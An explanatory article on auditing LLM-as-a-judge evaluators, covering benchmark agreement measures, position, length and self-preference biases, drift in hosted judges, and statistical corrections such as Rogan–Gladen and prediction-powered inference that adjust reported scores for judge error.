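JudgeBench and MT-Bench measure different abilities. Of 21 judges, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth at matching human preferences on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where it picked the correct answer only 66% of the time. MiniMax M2.7 ranked 17th on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked near the top on both, finishing first or second each time.

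Some of this change in ranking reflects how close the judges were on MT-Bench. Their kappas ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51, each with a margin of error of roughly 0.03, so several judges with adjacent ranks could easily swap places. On JudgeBench, kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama's fall is too large to be noise, even with only 350 pairs.

MT-Bench may also fail to show how much judges have improved. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 had almost identical kappas on MT-Bench (0.45, 0.45 and 0.46), but their kappas on JudgeBench rose from 0.31 to 0.49 to 0.61. On MT-Bench, the judges already match human votes about as often as people match one another, which leaves little room for a better judge to score higher. An evaluator who used only MT-Bench might choose the cheapest of the three and lose a lot of accuracy on maths or code.

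Even objective labels can give misleading results if the answer order is fixed. RewardBench's standard loading program for LLM judges always puts the better answer in position A. A judge that always picked A would therefore score 100%, and kappa would be zero for every judge because the correct label never changes. Norman and colleagues avoided this by randomising the positions.

Giving the judge a reference answer changes what the test measures, because the judge then mainly has to compare two answers instead of solving the problem or spotting a flaw in the reasoning. This is why GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong maths answers on MT-Bench when it had a reference solution. The evaluator should therefore audit the judge with a reference only if the judge will also have one in actual use.

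A reference answer can also lead the judge to reject a correct answer that takes a different approach, or to accept a wrong answer that repeats a mistake in the reference. To test for both, the evaluator can include correct answers that differ from the reference and deliberately give the judge a few wrong references.

### Where the missing ties went

Norman and colleagues report that raw agreement on MT-Bench overstates kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. They say, for example, that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. But if MT-Bench's three labels (A, B and tie) were equally common, as they describe, chance agreement would be one third, and kappa would be much higher:

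(0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78

The explanation is in the paper's definitions and appendix. Raw agreement leaves out every item that the human called a tie, while kappa uses the full set of human labels. The two figures therefore describe different items. An invented example with 1,000 comparisons shows how much this matters:

| | Human chose A | Human chose B | Human declared a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
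| Judge chose A | 340 | 60 | 100 |
| Judge chose B | 60 | 340 | 100 |

The judge agrees on 680 of the 800 items without ties, or 85%, and on 680 of all 1,000 items, or 68%. Chance agreement over all 1,000 items is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 40%, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.47, close to the paper's figure. Of the 38-point gap between 85% and 0.47, 17 points come from including the ties and 21 from correcting for chance. On the 800 items without ties, kappa would be 0.70.

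The published kappas are still useful for comparing judges on all three labels. They don't show that a judge is bad at picking a winner when people see one, and subtracting 40 points from another study's agreement rate would be a mistake. Evaluators can avoid this confusion by calculating both figures on the same items and reporting how often the judge and the people each declare a tie.

The paper also wrongly states that balanced labels raise chance agreement. They lower it, because chance matches are more common when one label dominates. The gap between raw agreement and kappa was smaller on RewardBench mainly because RewardBench has no ties and the judges made fewer mistakes there. With two balanced labels, kappa is 2p − 1, where p is raw agreement, so the gap is 1 − p, the judge's error rate. GPT-5.4 was right on 94.0% of pairs, which predicts a gap of 6.0 points, close to the published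 6.2.

### Two audit procedures

Norman and colleagues turned their findings into a five-step procedure for use before deploying a judge:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha with any raw agreement rate, and treat it as the main result.
2. Show every pair in both orders and report position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0 without caching.
4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
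5. If test-retest agreement exceeds 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

These steps would have exposed Qwen 3 8B, but they leave out self-preference and planted errors. The limit of 0.10 is a convention. A bias below the limit could still decide a close contest if one system's answers always appeared first. Running both orders and counting conflicting verdicts as ties reduces the harm from a bias above it.

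According to Lagonsin, Google advises evaluators to check that a judge's scores are stable across runs, compare them with expert verdicts using a chance-corrected measure, and use several judges. Separate judges can score separate criteria, such as accuracy and tone, so that polished writing doesn't raise the accuracy score. Evaluators can also have at least two different models judge the same output and look for disagreement.

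The evidence for separate criteria is mixed, since splitting up a rubric made judges less accurate in RAND's tests. As with human raters, a majority vote among models is more accurate than a single verdict only if the models make different mistakes. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) therefore recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. Judges also agree when they are all correct, so the evaluator needs some known answers to check whether judges that agree are right or are making the same mistake.

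### Estimating several biases together

Testing for each bias separately can give misleading results when biases overlap. Suppose an OpenAI judge gives high scores to GPT answers, which are also longer than the others. A comparison of average scores can't show whether the judge favours GPT, long answers or better answers.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, propose a regression that estimates these effects at the same time. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, model each score from an underlying value φ:

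φ = b₀ + b(grader) + b(system) + b(grader, system)

The grader term measures how generous a person or an LLM judge is, and the system term measures how good the system's answers are. The last term measures whether a particular grader is unusually generous to a particular system, which is where self-preference would appear. For a scale from 1 to 10, the regression also estimates cut-offs c₁ to c₉ that turn φ into a grade:

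log(P(score ≤ j) / P(score > j)) = c_j − φ

If an average grader has a 50% chance of giving an answer a score of 6 or less, a grader whose term is 1 lower has a 73% chance of doing so.

For pairwise choices, Dubois and colleagues add a length term for each grader:

log(P(A chosen) / P(B chosen)) = b(pair) + b(grader) + γ(grader) × (length of A − length of B)

Suppose γ is 0.4 per 100 tokens for the judge and 0.1 for human raters. If two answers are otherwise equally likely to win but one is 100 tokens longer, the judge would choose the longer one 60% of the time and human raters would choose it 52% of the time. The difference between the two values of γ shows how much more the judge favors length than human raters do. If the order of the answers is random, the evaluator can add a term for position in the same way.

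The regression can also explain low agreement. In one of the paper's examples, Krippendorff's alpha between people and LLM judges was below zero, suggesting severe disagreement. It rose substantially after the researchers adjusted for each grader's average harshness, so most of the disagreement came from some graders being consistently harsher than others.

The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect instead of a single estimate. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* notes that the method can also handle pass-or-fail verdicts and counts of mistakes. All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data with biases that the researchers built in, so they show how to find those biases but don't measure how common they are in real judges.

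A regression also cannot replace a well-designed test. If every long answer comes from GPT, no formula can separate the effect of length from self-preference, so the data must include long and short answers from each system. Adjusting for length can also remove credit for useful detail, as with Arena's style control, so padded copies of the same answer remain the cleaner test. If all the graders are LLMs with the same bias, that bias will appear as quality in the regression. Including some human scores or known answers makes the bias easier to detect.

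### When a hosted judge changes

A company that hosts a model can change it after the audit. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* describes three such changes in one month. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, five chatbot set-ups scored the same 55 policies twice a day, and some of their verdicts shifted abruptly:

| Chatbot | What changed | Visible sign |
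|---|---|---|
| Mistral | From 27 September, its average confidence in scores of presidential actions fell from 4.1 to 2.9 out of 5, and those scores became milder | A redesigned interface |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | On six days in September, it wrote longer comments and rated reforms as less contested | It gave a different date for the end of its training data when asked |
| Claude Opus 5 | On five days in mid-September, it gave many more neutral scores and was less confident | None |

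Mistral's average confidence was lower on every day after the change than on any day before it, so the change was larger than ordinary noise. Opus 5 returned to normal on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, but the reason is unknown. An evaluator who had used Opus 5 to score one system that week and a rival the next might have mistaken the judge's change for a difference between the systems.

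The study had chatbots judge policies rather than AI answers, and it used consumer chat pages, where the company controls the model version and hidden instructions. Dated model versions accessed through an API should be more stable, though Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes silently update those too. A model that runs on the evaluator's own computers avoids this risk.

Rescoring a fixed set of saved answers before each round of evaluation can reveal whether the judge has changed. Suppose a judge normally changes its verdict on 2% of 300 saved answers, or about six. If it changes 20 verdicts, the judge itself has almost certainly changed in some way. People also need to label the saved answers to show whether the new verdicts are better or worse.

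Saved answers won't reveal problems with new kinds of content, so people should also check some recent verdicts. Netflix does this with a judge that screens AI-written explanations of why a viewer might like a title. According to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), people regrade about 300 explanations a week, and Netflix retunes the judge if its verdicts diverge from theirs. A person must approve any change to the criteria. Netflix also checks whether the judge rejected an explanation for the same reason as the human raters, which helps catch verdicts that are right by luck. Netflix hasn't published figures on how well the process works.

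A weekly sample of 300 can miss a small change. If the judge agrees with people 90% of the time, the margin of error for the difference between two weeks is about 5 points, so a 2-point decline would become clear only after several weeks.

A full audit is worth repeating whenever the evaluator changes the judge's model, prompt, rubric or rating scale. It is also necessary when the judge starts grading a new kind of task, or a system from its own model family. If the audit leads to a new judge, the evaluator should rescore the old answers with the new judge before comparing them with new answers.

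## Correcting reported scores for judge error

A judge that passes an audit still makes mistakes, and averaging thousands of verdicts doesn't cancel them out. If the judge accepts many bad answers, a weak system's pass rate will be too high. The evaluator can correct the score with a calibration set, a smaller group of answers that both people and the judge have labelled.

### Why a raw pass rate is biased

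Let θ be the share of a system's answers that are truly good. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of good answers that it accepts, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of bad answers that it rejects. It therefore accepts bad answers at a rate of 1 − q₀, and its overall pass rate is:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Its pass rate is 0.3 + 0.6θ:

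| Truly good answers | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 33% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 83% | 80% |
| 100% | 90% |

This judge overestimates the share of good answers when the true share is below 75% and underestimates it when the true share is above 75%. It also shrinks every difference between systems to 0.6 of its true size, because its Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) is 0.6. When J is zero, the judge accepts good and bad answers equally often, so its pass rate provides no information about quality.

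This shrinking would preserve the ranking if the judge's error rates were the same for every system, but they can differ. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, used GPT-4's answers to MMLU as the answer key, although only 84% of them were right. They graded Claude Sonnet and hypothetical models made by correcting some of Claude's wrong answers. The improved models came out in the wrong order, because a model lost a point whenever it corrected a mistake that GPT-4 shared. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time but erred at random kept the ranking almost intact.

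### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the formula for θ gives the true rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the judge in the example, a raw score of 50% becomes (0.5 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 33%, and a raw score of 80% becomes 83%. The gap between the two systems grows from 30 points to 50 because the correction divides it by J.

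The evaluator only has estimates of the error rates, which makes the corrected score uncertain. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as:

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge grades, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the calibration set. Suppose the calibration set has 100 of each and n is very large, so the first term is close to zero. For the corrected score of 33%, the second term is 0.67² × 0.21 / 100 = 0.00093 and the third is 0.33² × 0.09 / 100 = 0.00010. The square root of their sum is 0.032. Dividing by J gives a standard error of 0.054, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 10.5 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 44%.

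About 90% of this variance comes from the second term, which reflects uncertainty about how often the judge accepts bad answers. Having the judge grade more answers cannot reduce that term. With 1,000 test answers, the margin would be 11.7 points, not much wider than with a million.

Lee and colleagues recommend a slightly different interval, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate. This helps with small samples, but here it changes the range only slightly, to 22%–43%. In simulations with this judge, 1,000 test answers and 200 human labels, their intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Ordinary intervals around the raw score almost never did, except when the true rate was close to the point where the bias disappears.

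### Dividing the labelling budget

Since most of the uncertainty concerns bad answers, the evaluator should label more of them. The margin is smallest when:

m₀ / m₁ = (1 − θ)√(q₀(1 − q₀)) / (θ√(q₁(1 − q₁)))

With 200 labels and a true rate of 33%, the best split is about 151 bad answers and 49 good ones, which lowers the margin from 10.5 to 9.4 points. Lee and colleagues propose a simpler rule for accurate judges, which uses the raw score and the ratio of the judge's two error rates:

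m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1)√((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁))

The evaluator first labels a pilot sample, such as ten good and ten bad answers, to estimate the error rates, then chooses the remaining answers to match the ratio. For a raw score of 50%, this gives 127 bad and 73 good answers and a margin of 9.6 points. For a raw score of 80%, it gives 60 bad and 140 good answers.

Nobody knows which answers are bad until people have labelled them, but a random sample is often good enough. If a third of a system's answers are good, 200 random ones will include about 133 bad and 67 good, which gives a margin of 9.5 points. A random sample also allows a more precise correction.

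### Prediction-powered inference

Suppose people label 200 random answers from the system that scored 50%, and the judge again turns out to have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7:

| | People accept | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 54 | 42 | 96 |
| Judge rejects | 6 | 98 | 104 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

People accept 30% of the answers in the sample. The judge accepts 48% of them, compared with 50% of the full test set, so the sample probably contains a slightly smaller share of good answers than the test set. Prediction-powered inference starts from the human acceptance rate and adds the difference between the judge's two rates, which gives 30% + (50% − 48%) = 32%.

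This adjustment assumes that every extra answer the judge accepts is a good one. In the sample, people accept 56% of the answers that the judge accepts (54 of 96) and 6% of those it rejects (6 of 104). An extra acceptance is therefore worth only about half a good answer. The tuned version of the method multiplies the adjustment by a weight, λ:

θ = human average + λ × (judge's test average − judge's calibration average)

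For a very large test set, the best λ in this example is 0.56 − 0.06 = 0.50, so the estimate is 31%. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to quality, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would be close to the human average.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 30% | 6.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 33% | 9.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 32% | 6.3 points |
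| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 31% | 5.3 points |

Rogan–Gladen does worst here because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, not to measure the system directly. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the calibration set is a random sample, even untuned prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. The paper also proves that for pass-or-fail labels and large samples, no standard method is more precise than the tuned version.

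Prediction-powered inference is also easier to extend to rating scales, because it works directly with average scores. With six categories, Rogan–Gladen requires estimating 30 error rates. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that gave too many middling scores to 1,000 conference papers. It rated 312 papers "weak accept" when the true number was 250. The correction reduced the count to 265, but the corrected counts varied much more between simulations.

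### When the calibration set comes from elsewhere

Rogan–Gladen is the better choice when the share of good answers differs between the calibration set and the test set. Suppose the evaluator deliberately chose 100 good and 100 bad answers for calibration. The human average would be 50%, and the judge would accept 60% of the set. Untuned prediction-powered inference would give 50% + (50% − 60%) = 40%, while Rogan–Gladen would still give 33%. The same problem arises when a team reuses labels from an older, weaker version of its system.

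Rogan–Gladen still requires the judge's error rates to stay the same, which is doubtful if the new answers are easier or harder to grade. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied the correction to 35 scores, mostly for subsets that were easier than the data used to estimate the error rates. Thirty of the corrected scores were above 100%, and 28 of those had confidence intervals entirely above 100%. In the worked example, any raw score above 90% would give a corrected score above 100%. These errors are obvious, but a slight change in the error rates gives a wrong score that still looks plausible.

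### When human labels alone are better

An evaluator who has 200 human labels from the system being evaluated could report their average. Lee and colleagues worked out when Rogan–Gladen is more precise than this average, assuming a large calibration set and unlimited judge verdicts. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, it must be right more than 85% of the time for the correction to be more precise. With 90% accuracy, the correction helps only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

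In theory, tuned prediction-powered inference can't do worse than human labels alone, because the evaluator can set λ to zero. But estimating λ adds noise when there are few labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues tested the methods on Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using a random tenth of the votes (41 to 49 per pair) for calibration. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with untuned prediction-powered inference and 27 to 30 with the tuned version.

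The paper doesn't compare these with human votes alone, but the usual formula gives widths of about 23 to 26 points for samples of that size, so the judges seem to have added nothing. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* made the comparison directly for workers' ratings of AI outputs and found that intervals using LLM judges were about 2% to 12% wider than human-only ones. Its judges predicted the ratings no better than a simple model based on the words in each response. With a weak judge and few labels, it makes sense to report the human average.

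### Sharing one calibration set across models

Labelling a new calibration set for every model is expensive, so a team may want to estimate the judge's error rates once and reuse them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing them can reverse a comparison between models.

Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small open-weight models, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key was the ground truth. Fiedler used a third of the 717 questions as the calibration set and the rest as the test set. On the test set, Gemma answered 76.6% of questions correctly and Qwen 71.8%. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

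| Method | Judged by Mistral Large | Judged by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

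Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, which put Gemma behind in the raw scores. J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. When two models share a calibration set, Rogan–Gladen divides the raw gap between them by a single value of J. Here it used Qwen's, which changed the gap from −12.7 to about −33. The raw gap already had the wrong sign, and the correction more than doubled its size. The corrected interval excluded zero by a wide margin, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt that Qwen was better.

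Fiedler shows that prediction-powered inference does not help if the models share labels, because it then also has to divide the raw gap by J and becomes identical to Rogan–Gladen. Using separate labels for each model removed the false certainty, but J for Gemma was so close to zero that the Rogan–Gladen interval became useless. Tuned prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead with the same total number of labels as the shared design. It overstated Gemma's lead, probably because the method relies mostly on the calibration questions when judges are this weak, and an unlucky split apparently gave Gemma a larger lead on those questions.

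Comparing a judge's J across models can show beforehand that sharing one correction between them is unsafe. In biology, Mistral Large's J was 0.29 lower for Gemma than for Qwen, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.46. But an interval that includes zero doesn't mean that sharing is safe. On maths questions, the same judge's J differed by 0.12 between the two models, with an interval that just included zero. The models' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen, with an interval from 3.0 to 15.6.

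An accurate gap between two models' scores doesn't prove that the scores themselves are accurate. On law questions, the raw scores from Mistral Large as judge were 72% for Gemma and 70% for Qwen, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. The judge overrated both models by about 39 points, so the gap between them was still almost exactly right.

### How many human labels a judge can save

A better correction can't overcome the limits of a weak judge. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts and the true labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that, however many answers the judge grades, it can make each human label worth at most this many labels:

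1 / (1 − ρ²)

In the worked example, ρ² is 0.30, so the factor is 1.43 and 200 labels are as useful as 287 would be without a judge. The tuned version of prediction-powered inference reaches this limit when the test set is very large.

Their main theorem shows that if a judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the answers of the model it grades, then ρ² is at most 0.5. The factor is therefore at most 2, so an evaluator who would need 1,000 human labels without the judge still needs at least 500 with it.

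To see why, suppose a model gives 900 good answers and 100 bad ones, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes.

| Judge's mistakes | ρ² | Value of each human label |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects 100 good answers, accepts no bad ones | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| Rejects 90 good answers, accepts 10 bad ones | 0.39 | 1.6 |
| Rejects no good answers, accepts all 100 bad ones | None | 1.0 |

Even in the first row, half the answers the judge rejects are good, so a rejection is weak evidence of a fault. In the last row, the judge accepts every answer, so it agrees with the truth 90% of the time but provides no information. A high agreement rate therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of labels needed.

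The theorem assumes pass-or-fail scores, a random sample of human labels and a correction that is right on average. Comparing the judge's accuracy with the model's also makes most sense when grading an answer is about as hard as producing one. In preference tests, the main condition often fails. A model that wins half its contests scores 50%, and a judge may agree with people more often than that, so the limit of 2 doesn't apply, although the general formula does. If such a judge is right 70% of the time whichever answer people prefer, ρ² is 0.16 and each human label is worth only 1.19 labels without the judge.

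In tests on MMLU with models from 2023 and 2024, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it was always below 2. Using the judge's confidence instead of a plain verdict helped somewhat. These judges are now old, but the theorem applies to any judge that is no more accurate than the model it grades, which is common when a company tests its newest model.

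A judge can save more ground-truth labels if it is clearly better at grading than the model is at answering. Dorner and colleagues show that when a judge makes half as many errors as the model, it can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 4, instead of 2. A reference answer may help a judge reach that level of accuracy.

Evaluators can also need fewer human labels if they don't choose which answers to label at random. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) considers whether an update has made a model worse. Items on which the old and new versions agree can't affect the difference, so people need to label only the others. If the versions disagree on 10% of items, this requires about a tenth as many labels. A judge can help choose which disagreements people check first, as long as every disagreement keeps some minimum chance of selection. A bad judge would then waste labels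 but not invalidate the result.

### What to report with a score

Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates and the calibration design with every corrected score. For the worked example, a report could contain:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What the score estimates | The share of answers that dietitians would accept |
| Raw score | 50% of 10,000 answers |
| Judge | Exact model version, prompt and date |
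| Human labels | 200 random answers from this system, of which dietitians accepted 60 |
| Judge's error rates | Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.70, J = 0.60 ± 0.11 |
| Correction | Tuned prediction-powered inference |
| Corrected score | 31% ± 5 points, including uncertainty from both the test answers and the human labels |

A comparison of two models should also report J for each model, the difference between the two J values with an interval, and whether the models shared a calibration set. If both models answered the same questions, the interval for the gap between them should account for this, since a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other. When J is low or differs between the models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of searching for the correction that gives the most favourable result.

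*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* introduces evalstats, a free program that does these calculations. It selects a random sample for people to label, checks whether the labelled items look representative, and corrects averages, intervals and differences between models.

All these corrections assume that the human labels are right. Suppose a third of the answers are good, and people accept all of them but also accept 20% of the bad ones. They will then accept 47% of all answers, and the corrected score will approach 47% instead of the true 33% as they label more. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for human mistakes as well, but the evaluator has to know how often people make them. The method also requires people and the judge to err independently, which is unlikely if the same confident tone misleads both.

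*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) avoids human labels by combining several imperfect measurements, such as verdicts from different judges. The method assumes that their errors are independent after accounting for features such as an item's difficulty. This is often doubtful for LLMs because they can make the same mistakes. When it is doubtful, the paper recommends collecting trustworthy labels if possible.
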